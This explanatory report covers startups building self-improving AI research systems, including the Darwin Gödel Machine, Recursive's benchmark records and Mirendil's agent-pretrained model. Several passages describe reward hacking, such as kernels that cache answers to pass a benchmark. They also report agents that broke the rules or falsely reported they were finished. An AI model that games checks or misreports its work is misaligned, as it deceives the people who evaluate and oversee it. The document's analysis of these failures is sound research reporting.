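Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat have worked together for nearly 30 years, much of that time on making thousands of computers work as one. At Google they created MapReduce, which splits a large calculation among many machines, and helped create Bigtable, which spreads a huge database across them. *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes these systems as foundations of cloud computing. Dean also co-founded the deep learning group Google Brain in 2011 and became chief scientist of Google DeepMind when Google merged its two AI laboratories in 2023.

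That experience suits Discovery Loop's plan to run many experiments in parallel. Dean writes that within days of the launch the team had built its own distributed file system and a scheduler for its computing cluster.

Quoc Le's earlier research is closer to self-improvement. He is known for AutoML, software that makes design choices for a machine learning model in place of an engineer. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, helped lead the technical work on Gemini.

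*Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, wrongly says that Dean founded the company with four long-time colleagues. Dean himself names only Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le.

### Noeri and Ineffable Intelligence

Noeri's founders, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, remain at Stanford. According to Noeri, Choi has shown that a small model coordinating other models and tools can beat much larger models at a fraction of the cost. Guestrin has worked on models that act as their own teachers and learn from their mistakes. He also co-founded Turi, a machine learning company that Apple bought in 2016, and then built Apple's central AI organisation.

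Choi is also affiliated with Nvidia, which invested in Noeri. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centred AI, announced in January 2025 that she was joining from Nvidia, but a later speaker biography, the Vector Institute's *Professor Yejin Choi*, lists her at both. Nvidia therefore already knew her work well, so its decision to invest was better informed than most but less independent.

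David Silver, the founder of Ineffable, led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games. Ineffable wants to extend this kind of learning to much broader problems, where success is harder to score than a win at Go.

### Where the founders worked last

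The six companies have 19 founders, counting only Silver at Ineffable and not the six people given the title of co-founder in September. The table lists each founder's main employer immediately before the new company, or the earlier job if the founder kept one.

| Last employer | Founders | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals, Le, Silver, Rocktäschel | 6 |
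| A university | Clune, Choi, Guestrin | 3 |
| Anthropic | Neyshabur, Mehta | 2 |
| Google or Anthropic | Goldie, Mirhoseini | 2 |
| A startup they had co-founded | Socher, Shi | 2 |
| OpenAI | Tobin | 1 |
| Meta | Tian | 1 |
| Salesforce | Xiong | 1 |
| Unclear | Dosovitskiy | 1 |

Google is the largest source of founders, with six, or eight if Goldie and Mirhoseini also came directly from there. At least four of the six (Dean, Vinyals, Silver and Rocktäschel) worked at Google DeepMind. Several other founders worked at Google earlier, including both of Mirendil's. Goldie says that Le managed her and Mirhoseini for almost ten years, and Dean once wrote her a performance review.

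But four of the six founders from Google left together to start Discovery Loop. Without that company, Google and Anthropic would have two each, plus any of Ricursive's two founders who belong to either. The count is weak evidence that people who want to build self-improving AI are especially likely to leave Google. Google has also employed many AI researchers for a long time, so it would probably have the most founders on the list even if its staff left at the same rate as everyone else's.

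OpenAI accounts for only one founder in this count. The Star lists Tobin, Clune and Shi as all coming from there, but Clune and Shi had left years earlier. The low number does not mean that few people leave OpenAI to found companies, since its former leaders have also started well-funded labs that are not on this list, such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta also accounts for only one founder, Tian. The count does not distinguish people who resigned from people who lost their jobs.

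### Why they say they left

Dean has explained his decision in the most detail. About twelve hours after leaving Google, he appeared at Stanford and was asked what he could do outside the company that he could not do inside it. *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that he did not criticise Google. He said that everyone in a small company can concentrate on one goal, without the distractions of a large organisation, and that a small team with enough money can now rent computing power that only companies like Google used to have. He admitted that leaving made him a little nervous.

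According to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*, Dean told Wired that the idea had come together only in recent weeks. He had already told University of Washington graduates in June that tools to accelerate scientific discovery were worth building.

Google's public response was friendly. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages to staff from chief executive Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, Pichai wrote that Dean wanted "to try something new" and that Google was excited to support him. Google will also collaborate with the new company on research into machine learning systems, and GeekWire reports that it will supply computing power for at least the first year. But Pichai had reportedly held several meetings to try to persuade the four founders to stay.

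Google was having a difficult summer when they left. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) describes a flagship model that was months late, researchers moving to competitors and staff resigning over a Pentagon contract. Dean gave none of these as a reason for leaving, but he might not have mentioned them even if they had mattered to him, because Google is an investor in his company and its cloud provider.

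If, as Dean argues, a small company's advantage is that everyone works on one thing, Recursive loses some of that advantage because Socher also runs You.com. Its seven other founders can make up for this, and a full-time chief technology officer may matter more to the research than a full-time chief executive.

Neyshabur's stated reason for co-founding Mirendil is to sell other organisations the ability to use AI to improve AI. One customer might be a university biology laboratory that has no machine learning team. Dina reports that the large laboratories use AI this way internally, while their terms of service stop outsiders from doing the same. The founders could hardly have pursued this plan at Anthropic, their old employer. Anthropic could in principle sell such a product, but it would be helping other organisations to build their own models.

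Goldie and Mirhoseini say that AI is now good enough to handle all of chip design, whereas AlphaChip handled only one part. They also want to design chips for any company, which they could not easily do as employees of one chip designer.

Recursive's founders talk more about their goal than about the jobs they left. Socher told Amazon that he wants to "automate the scientific method itself". The Decoder reports that Rocktäschel refers to science fiction writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", a point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb.

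Choi's reason is more practical. She told Bloomberg that the idea for Noeri came partly from a Stanford microbiology and immunology team that wanted cheaper ways to use OpenAI's models. She said a small AI that had learned to use other models did better than GPT-5 (quoted by Dina).

### What a research record can predict

A founder's record is a good predictor of whether a company can hire, because good researchers want to work with other good researchers. Dean writes that Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within a day of its launch, and that the team interviewed more than 400 people before it had an office. Recursive recruited much of Clune's old group.

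The founders' experience should also help with tasks they have done before, such as running large computing clusters or persuading chip engineers to trust an unfamiliar layout. It should help them choose research directions too, while people still have to do that. But if these companies succeed, they will automate more and more of that work, and the founders' judgement will matter less.

It is much harder to predict from the founders' careers whether an improvement loop will keep producing better improvers, because no founder has yet built one that does so at the scale these companies promise. Clune, Le and Mehta have come closest, and their work makes them better placed than most to try.

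Other people also deserve credit for some of the founders' earlier work. Amplify credits Dosovitskiy with inventing the Vision Transformer, but the paper has twelve authors. AlphaChip depended on Google's chip engineers, who helped define what a good layout was and took responsibility for using it. A founder who leaves keeps what they learned from such a project but has to replace the colleagues, computing power and willing customer.

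The founders' business experience is more mixed. Socher and Guestrin have each sold a machine learning company to a large buyer, and Shi helped build one that sells to businesses. That experience is encouraging for Noeri, which has a similar business model. It is less informative about Recursive, because MetaMind and Cresta sold tools that companies could use immediately, while Socher says Recursive will need years to build its technology.

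## Recursive: evolutionary search over code and training methods

Recursive's approach builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent from Jeff Clune's university group that rewrites its own code. The DGM is a well-documented example of the open-ended search that Recursive wants to scale up. In June 2026 the company published results from a newer system that improves the training of small language models and the code that runs on AI chips. This work is more useful in practice than the DGM's, but Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, says it is not yet recursive self-improvement.

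### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the mathematical proofs in Schmidhuber's proposal with a test of each change.

Each agent in the DGM consists of a language model and a Python program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model its tools and organises its work. The DGM can edit the scaffold but not the model. The first agent had a deliberately basic scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

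The search ran for 80 rounds and produced one new agent in each. In every round, the system picks a parent at random from an archive of all the working agents so far. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simple version of the rule, the chance is proportional to $s/(1+c)$, where $s$ is the score and $c$ is the number of working children. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 30 percent and has no children gets 0.3. The weaker agent is three times as likely to be the next parent because the rule favors agents that have been explored less.

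The parent reviews the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a feature that would have helped. It then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

The child takes a coding test in stages because testing is expensive. It first gets ten tasks to check that it can still edit code, then 50 more if it passes. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source Python projects, testing continued to 200 tasks in total only if the child solved more than 40 percent of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive.

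Any child that runs and can still edit code then joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors included two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only the best version so far would have discarded both.

### What the DGM achieved

The first agent solved 20.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best agent solved 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because an older model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edited the scaffolds.

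The Polyglot result also shows that the scores used to select an agent can overstate its ability. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Choosing the top scorer among many agents on a small test partly selects for luck. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat high too, although luck matters less over 200 tasks than over 50.

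The improvements were sensible and ordinary. The DGM gave its agents one tool for viewing selected lines of a file and another for replacing a single piece of text. It also had them attempt a task several times, taking earlier attempts into account, and use a model to choose the best solution.

The most important result for recursive self-improvement comes from comparing the full DGM with a version in which the original agent made all the edits. In that version, the new agents got better at coding but were never used to improve other agents, so in the earlier notation $P$ improved while $R$ stayed the same. This version improved in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the full DGM continued to improve. That is direct evidence that the better agents were also better at making agents, which is the harder of the two conditions for recursion.

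Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without the archive, which always edited the latest working agent. It did worse too, because a bad edit made every later improvement harder. Both comparisons support the design, but repeating them many times would be slow and expensive, since a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred high model usage fees.

### Why the fixed model matters

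The DGM improved how its agents used a language model, but not the model itself. A better file viewer helps an agent find a bug, but it won't help if the model cannot work out why the code fails. Gains from the scaffold alone must therefore run out eventually.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the first agent and the best one with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, about the same as before, while the best agent solved 59.5 percent. The DGM's improvements carried over to the newer model and raised the score by more than they had with the original one. But Anthropic made the newer model, so the extra gain came from outside the loop.

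To improve its own model as well, an agent would have to rewrite the script that trains the model and then run the training. The paper leaves this for future work because it needs so much computing power. Testing a new scaffold means running it on a few dozen programming tasks, but testing a new pretraining method means training at least a small model. This is one reason a company pursuing the idea needs far more money than a university group.

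The DGM also could not change its search procedure, which determined how it chose parents and which agents it kept. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can edit its own procedure for making modifications.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026), another successor, addresses a weak assumption in the DGM, that an agent which is better at coding is also better at improving itself. An agent could be good at fixing other people's bugs and still have poor ideas about what to change in its own scaffold. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore guides its search with a measure based on clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants, which counts what an agent's descendants achieve as well as the agent's own score.

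### The company's thesis

Recursive's thesis, as Socher put it to Amazon, is that "AI is code, and AI can code". The training script, the scaffold and the programs that run on the chips are all software, so a system that writes software well can edit everything that goes into making an AI model, including the next version of itself. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a July 2026 conference talk, Socher (2026) said that AI had been able to code over long enough stretches for only about six to eight months.

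An AI that can edit all this code also needs a way to predict which edits will help. Socher argues that AI can learn this too, based on the history of his own field, language processing. Researchers used to rely on linguists to decide which features of a sentence a program should use. Neural networks then learned the features from data and did better. In Socher's experience, AI improves whenever a learned system replaces a manual process, and designing AI still involves many manual processes.

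The analogy is reasonable, but it works best where success is easy to measure, as in machine translation, where developers could compare the output with a human translation. Recursive has started with parts of AI research that are similarly easy to score.

Rocktäschel worked on rainbow teaming, one precedent for a system that finds its own weaknesses. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* describes it as two AI systems that develop together while one keeps searching for the other's weaknesses. Each improvement in one gives the other something new to attack, so the tests never run out and human researchers don't have to write new benchmarks whenever the system masters the old ones.

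Socher says true recursive self-improvement requires an AI to recognise its own shortcomings, have access to everything used to make it, from pretraining to the scaffold, and then update the whole system in its next version. The DGM meets this definition only in part, because it could not change its model.

### The June 2026 results

Recursive published its first results on June 11, 2026, four weeks after it came out of stealth. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automates the whole improvement loop. The system follows many lines of research at once and keeps useful information from earlier experiments. It can also combine promising lines, whereas each new agent in the DGM had a single parent.

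The company tested the system on three public benchmarks and reports a new record on each.

| Benchmark | Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one chip | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible | Training time | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
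| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 GPU kernels | Average score (higher is better, limit 1.0) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

**NanoChat Autoresearch** comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who set up a small training script for agents to improve and let an agent work on it overnight. The score is the model's validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is given in bits per byte, the average amount of information needed to correct the model's predictions for each byte of text, so lower is better.

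Recursive compared its system with autoresearch@home, a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had been improving the same script. Recursive's system started from Karpathy's original script and reached a loss 2.8 percent lower than the project's best. Losses on this task fall slowly, so this difference is larger than it sounds. The project's best version needs roughly 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match the quality of Karpathy's overnight run. Socher says the search took a little more than a day or two.

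Karpathy's script already contains some good design decisions, so Recursive ran the search again from a much cruder model. The loss fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's best. But the system had reached a clearly better 0.9109 from Karpathy's script, so the human starting point still improved the final result. Recursive cautions that the models behind its system may already have known many of the public techniques, so the second run does not prove that the system discovered them independently.

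The best solutions combined many changes. One of the largest gains came from improving the model's memory of the last few words. Socher describes tables that store information about pairs and triples of neighbouring word fragments and feed it into the model through adjustable gates. He calls such ideas truly novel, but tables of short word sequences are an old tool in language processing, so the novelty more likely lies in how the system built them into this model.

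**The NanoGPT speedrun** is a public competition to train a model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to a validation loss of 3.28 on eight Nvidia H100 chips as fast as possible. Recursive's system cut the record time by 2.2 seconds, or 2.8 percent. Socher said it made training "another two seconds" faster, which suggests it started from the existing record rather than a basic script.

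In Amazon's announcement of its cloud agreement with Recursive, Socher said that the system "can outperform years of human optimization", which is generous. According to 4o4 AI, participants cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. That took 77 records, each cutting the time by between 4 and 5 percent on average. Recursive's 2.8 percent is a normal contribution to the competition, and perhaps a good one, since easy speedups are harder to find now. But the system did not repeat two years of human work in a few days. Amazon's announcement is also wrong to claim that it beat a purely human record, because AI agents already held four of the records by April.

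In July, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimated that each further 1 percent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, people could have produced Recursive's improvement for about $7,000 plus the cost of computing, which is a small amount for a company with $650 million. To change the economics of AI research, the system would have to produce many such gains cheaply or find gains that people would miss.

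Speedrun results can also be useful outside the competition. Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training), appeared in an early speedrun record, and developers have since used it to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But in an April note about the speedrun, METR (2026) warned that what helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help one with more than 100 billion. Pretraining is also only one part of AI research, so a faster speedrun does not mean that the other parts speed up equally.

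**SOL-ExecBench** measures the speed of GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. SOL stands for "speed of light", an engineering term for the fastest the hardware could go. A kernel scores 0.5 if it is as fast as an optimised version written with PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, and 1.0 if it reaches the chip's estimated maximum speed.

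The previous best average of 0.699 was therefore about 40 percent of the way from the PyTorch baseline to the limit, and Recursive's 0.754 is about 51 percent of the way. The company describes this as an 18 percent reduction in the remaining gap. The score measures closeness to the limit, not running time, so this does not mean the kernels run 18 percent faster. Socher says that the gains covered every category of kernel and that the team had no kernel specialists. The search took a couple of days.

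This may be the most directly useful of the three results. Speeding up a heavily used kernel makes every experiment that runs it cheaper. But competitors can easily copy the advantage once the code is public, and Recursive has released the artifacts from all three sets of runs.

### How Recursive checked for reward hacking

A system could cheat on any of the three benchmarks. A kernel could, for example, save an answer from an earlier call and return it instead of redoing the calculation. If a system tries thousands of versions of a training script and reports only the best run, that run may have won because of random variation.

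As a first precaution, Recursive chose benchmarks with clear measures, little variation between runs and evaluators that it could make harder to cheat. Its system checks each result for reward hacks and random variation before counting it as progress.

For NanoChat, Recursive found minor reward hacks in the best autoresearch@home solution, removed them, and ran the corrected version ten times with different random seeds. The 0.9372 in the table is the average of those runs. This comparison is fairer than one using the project's uncorrected score, but Recursive measured both results itself.

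Socher says the team worked with Nvidia to rule out reward hacks in the kernels, and that the results held up. Nvidia is well qualified to check this because it makes the chips, but it is also an investor in Recursive, so the check was not fully independent. The released code may be a better safeguard, because anyone with the right hardware can run it.

These checks will cover less of what can go wrong if Recursive moves on to goals that are harder to score, such as making a large model more honest.

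### What ordinary agents can do on a similar task

Prime Intellect, which trains models and builds tools for research agents, has run commercially available agents on another track of the NanoGPT speedrun. This track counts training steps and lets participants change only the optimizer and a few related settings. Recursive competed on the track that measures training time, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show how much an agent can do without Recursive's search system.

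In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect describes letting two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work on the speedrun for about two weeks in May. The agents did around 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the standard optimizer needed 3,500 steps, and the best public record at the start was 3,225. Claude Code finished at 2,930 steps, 2 percent below the human record at that point, which was 2,990.

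This is about the same margin as Recursive's on the timed track, and the agents had little more than text files with rules, plans and notes. But the team intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and also when an agent broke the rules or got stuck on one method. Claude Code repeatedly reported that it was finished and waited for instructions, losing about 22 hours this way in its first session.

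The agents also borrowed heavily from human participants, whose posts they could read. Much of Claude Code's final solution came from those posts. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

In August Prime Intellect repeated the experiment on a larger scale and cut off the agents' internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models. The agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record had fallen to 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times on fixed seeds and beat the target by a margin that luck would produce only about once in a thousand attempts.

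GPT-5.5, the model Codex used in May, closed only 8 percent of the gap without internet access. In May, when it could read other people's solutions, it had reached 2,950 steps. The August run was also much shorter and more strictly verified, so access to human ideas does not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains much of it.

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the August runs. Most models proposed similar improvements, and the best ones differed mainly in how they experimented. They repeated tests when a result was unclear and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the training script had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made training worse separately but improved it when combined.

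This supports the reasoning behind open-ended search, because a change that looks useless now can become useful later. But if a strong model already returns to old ideas on its own, Recursive's search system has less to add. The company could measure how much the system adds by giving the same models the same computing budget with and without it, much as Zhang and colleagues did when they switched off parts of the DGM.

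AI agents have done less well in other tests. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, in which the company Intology gave agents about 2.7 days without internet access, and they recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress. But agents have improved quickly. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that they struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints.

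This rapid improvement makes Recursive's June results harder to interpret, because they come partly from the company's search system and partly from the models inside it, which competitors may also be able to use. Better models would help Recursive too, but would not give it a lasting lead.

### Are these results recursive?

In his July talk, Socher called the NanoChat result an important milestone but "not actual RSI", because the system was improving another, smaller AI.

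The June system is therefore less recursive than the DGM, although it works on problems that matter more to AI developers. The DGM could change the agent that made the next change, but only by editing its scaffold. The June system changed training methods and kernels, which are closer to what determines a model's abilities, and applied them to other models. Recursive's plan requires a single loop in which the system changes training methods and kernels and applies them to the agent that makes the next change.

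Socher told Amazon that the system's advantage "will compound" as its research loops run autonomously. The three benchmark results cannot test this claim, because each shows a single improvement over someone else's best result.

### The planned Level 1 system

The Next Web reported in May that Recursive's next announced step was a "Level 1" autonomous training system, with a public launch planned for mid-2026. The system was to follow work on an AI with the abilities of "50,000 doctors". GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes this goal as "50,000 PhDs", so "doctors" presumably means researchers rather than physicians.

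The launch does not appear to have happened on schedule. Amazon did not mention Level 1 in its July 28 announcement and cited only the June benchmarks, which it called Recursive's "first public results". No later results seem to have appeared by the end of August. A delay of a few months would not be unusual for a company this young. Recursive may have decided to keep the system for its own use, but in May Socher was still saying that consumer applications would arrive within quarters, according to NDTV.

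## Mirendil and Discovery Loop: agents that do the work of a research team

Recursive has so far applied its system to benchmarks, where a program can score every change. Mirendil and Discovery Loop want agents to do most of the hands-on work of a research project, from writing the code to working out why an experiment failed. Mirendil has reported one completed project of this kind, in which a person still chose the questions. Discovery Loop has published a few numbers about its own work but no results.

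### Which decisions the researcher keeps

Mirendil's example is Mirendil-Base, the coding model that one researcher used agents to pretrain. The researcher chose the ideas and judged the results. The agents ran the experiments, diagnosed failures and, according to Rojas, wrote more than 99 percent of the code.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a coding model would learn more if its training data contained more bug reports. The table shows how that idea would move through a project with the same division of labour.

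| Stage | What has to happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask whether more bug reports would make the model better at code | Researcher |
| Preparation | Collect the reports, remove duplicates and write the training script | Agents |
| Trial runs | Train 20 small models with different shares of bug reports | Agents |
| Failure | Find out why one run crashed overnight, fix it and restart | Agents |
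| Comparison | Rank the 20 models by how well they predict code they have not seen | Agents |
| Judgement | Decide whether the winner is really better, was lucky or had seen the test code | Researcher |
| Commitment | Spend millions of dollars on a full training run with the change | Researcher |

Agents could plausibly do most of the work of choosing a language model's training data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project that trains language models, did this for a recent run. The team began with 152 public datasets containing about 25 trillion tokens, the small chunks into which a model divides text. It removed duplicates and benchmark answers, sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, and ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often the model should see each group. But somebody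 has to choose the benchmarks used to judge the data mixture, and a poor choice can lead to the wrong mixture even if every experiment runs perfectly.

Agents may even be better than people at some of the delegated work. According to an April note from METR, an agent system called Station found a bug while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, the training competition that Recursive also entered. The code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, and human participants had missed the problem for months.

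The researcher's part is harder to scale. If 200 agents each produce two results a day and each result takes ten minutes to check properly, checking one day's results would take a person about 67 hours. The researcher therefore has to check a sample or trust the agents' own summaries. Trusting the summaries gives the agents part of the judgement that the researcher was supposed to keep.

### Mirendil-Base

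Mirendil published three reports in autumn 2026. The first, *Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team*, appeared on October 21 and covers Mirendil-Base. *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives the model's size only as a range, between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. Press coverage does not give the amount of training data.

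Mirendil's main published result comes from its own test. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Mirendil-Base had the second-best average of five models at predicting code from seven outside repositories (collections of a software project's code). The article does not name the other four models or give the scores. Second place would be much more impressive against the best open models than against older ones.

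Developers commonly compare models that have only been through pretraining by how well they predict unseen text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that this is the best single guide to the progress of pretraining. Seemingly small differences in loss can matter a lot. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8.

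But a good prediction score does not guarantee a good finished model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came after pretraining. Mirendil-Base's rank is therefore evidence that the project produced a sound starting point, but finding out whether the model can fix a bug in a real program requires a separate test.

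According to Rojas, the computing cost of less than $10 million covers research and small-scale experiments, data processing and the agents' own use of AI models, as well as the final training run. It presumably excludes salaries. Mirendil had a team of 20 when it launched in June, so the "one researcher" presumably relied on tools and computing clusters that colleagues had built.

No outside group appears to have checked the cost, the staffing or the test result. Outsiders had little opportunity to test the model. EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) still listed access to Fern, the finished version, as "coming soon" on November 13.

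Marin has released its list of data sources, its processing code and the results of its trial runs, so other researchers can look for mistakes at each step. For Mirendil-Base, a useful minimum disclosure would be the number of training tokens, the chip hours, and the names and scores of the comparison models. Checking the claim about agents would also require a log of every time the researcher stepped in. In the May speedrun experiment with Claude Code and Codex, a much narrower task than pretraining a large model, people intervened around 100 times in two weeks.

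Even if every figure is right, the project was also not recursive self-improvement. 杨 describes Fern as the first model Mirendil developed itself, so the agents that built its base must have run on other developers' models. The process would begin to be recursive if agents running on Fern helped train its successor and the successor then did that job better.

### Fern

Mirendil announced Fern in late October in its second report, *Introducing Fern*. Fern 0.1 is Mirendil-Base after a short round of post-training. It can take in up to 10 million tokens at once, a limit known as the context window. According to 杨, that is about 23 megabytes of code, or nearly 500,000 lines. This is enough to hold all of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models, or the complete records of dozens of agent runs.

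A long context is useful for the kind of work Mirendil delegates. For example, a training run might fail on Thursday because of a setting that an agent changed on Monday. A model with a short context would need a search tool to go through four days of logs, and the tool may miss the change if nobody knows what to search for. Fern could read all the logs together. Mirendil also wants it to check pretraining data for duplicates and leaked test questions, which often involves matching two documents that are far apart.

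A model can accept 10 million tokens without using them well. Mirendil has checked Fern's basic long-context ability on RULER, a public benchmark in which a model must find or combine pieces of information hidden in long texts. Finding a planted sentence is easier than noticing that two ordinary log entries explain a failure. 杨 reports that Mirendil will publish full long-context results later, but does not give the RULER scores or the lengths tested.

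Mirendil could test Fern more convincingly on real logs that each contain a known fault, at several lengths up to the full 10 million tokens. It would also need to give a cheaper model the same logs and a good search tool. If that model found as many faults, Fern's long context would have little practical value for this work.

The company is pretraining two larger models, Mirendil-Base-Large, with 0.5 to 2 trillion parameters, and Mirendil-Base-XL, with 2 to 10 trillion. The XL range is 20 times the range for Mirendil-Base. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens. If the parameters in use grew 20-fold and nothing else changed, a project that cost just under $10 million would cost almost $200 million, and more if the larger model also needed more data. This may help explain why the company raised $1 billion after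 training its first model so cheaply.

### Lor

The third report, *Meet Lor*, introduced Lor, the platform on which Mirendil's agents work. Lor can coordinate hundreds of agents that write code and run experiments in parallel for days. A researcher can follow each agent, stop it and examine the results before choosing what to do next. Lor is free during its invitation-only beta.

MoveTheNeedle.news gives the example of a robotics team that wants a model to detect when a machine begins to lose alignment. The team's engineers would define the warning signs and choose a test on the real machine, while Lor's agents would handle the training code and experiments. The team would still have to pay for computing, and the article notes that potential customers do not yet know what a project will cost after the beta.

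Lor supports models from Anthropic and OpenAI, open-source models and Mirendil's own. This makes the platform useful before Fern is ready, but it also makes Mirendil partly dependent on larger competitors. Those companies' terms restrict the use of their models to develop rivals. Fern could reduce this dependence if it becomes good enough to replace the competitors' models.

Completed projects by outside customers would be the best evidence for Lor. A customer could report the total bill, how many days the project took and how often someone had to correct the agents. A second team doing the same project with ordinary coding agents would give a fair comparison, because most of Lor's potential customers can already buy Claude Code or Codex.

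### How much of the saving comes from agents

Magic, another startup, wants to build coding agents that automate AI research. Six weeks before Mirendil described its project, Magic reported even more efficient training runs and gave a different explanation. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) attributes the gain to tens of changes to the company's training recipe, meaning the model's architecture, optimizer, training objective and choice of data. It does not mention agents as a cause, although Magic's engineers may well have used them.

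Magic trained one model for about $500,000 and a second, with ten times the computation, for about $4 million. It compared both with leading open models on texts it had kept out of its training data, including private code from other startups. The scores below are in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Model | Training computation (trillion trillion operations) | Private code | Research papers | Maths solutions |
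|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, smaller run | 0.16 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, larger run | 1.63 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.95 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.60 | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |

The smaller run roughly matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-sixtieth of the computation, and the larger run beat all three open models on every test. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, confirmed the open models' scores, but nobody outside Magic seems to have confirmed Magic's.

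Some of the saving probably comes from specialisation. Magic gives less priority to subjects such as local news and sport, so it can use more of its computation for code and research. The same may be true of Mirendil-Base, which is also a coding model. However, a model can match a rival's prediction score and still be less capable. After a short period of further training on maths, Magic's smaller model solved 31 percent of a private set of competition problems, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65 percent. DeepSeek presumably spent far more on that stage of training.

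The two cost figures also differ in scope, since Magic's $4 million covers one training run and Mirendil's "less than $10 million" covers a whole project, including the experiments before the final run. Magic did three full-scale runs in 2026, totaling 7.4 trillion trillion operations. At the latest run's cost per operation, the three would have cost about $18 million, not counting smaller trials. Mirendil may therefore have spent less in total than Magic, but Magic was developing a new recipe for much of that time, and Mirendil may have relied more on known methods.

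At the prices implied by Magic's two runs, the computation needed to train Kimi K2 would cost between $7 million and $9 million. This estimate is rough, because a less experienced team would get less work out of the same chips, but it means that a laboratory could train a substantial model on current chips for less than $10 million, using a published recipe and no research agents. Mirendil's budget also had to cover experiments and the agents themselves, so its final run was probably smaller than Kimi K2's, or more efficient. The number of training tokens and active parameters would show which.

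A new company also benefits from years of public progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares small models trained on different combinations of public datasets and open recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold. The largest models in the study used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation in Magic's larger run, so the exact factors may not apply at that scale. Still, much of the progress that made pretraining more efficient by 2026 was available to Mirendil before its agents wrote any code.

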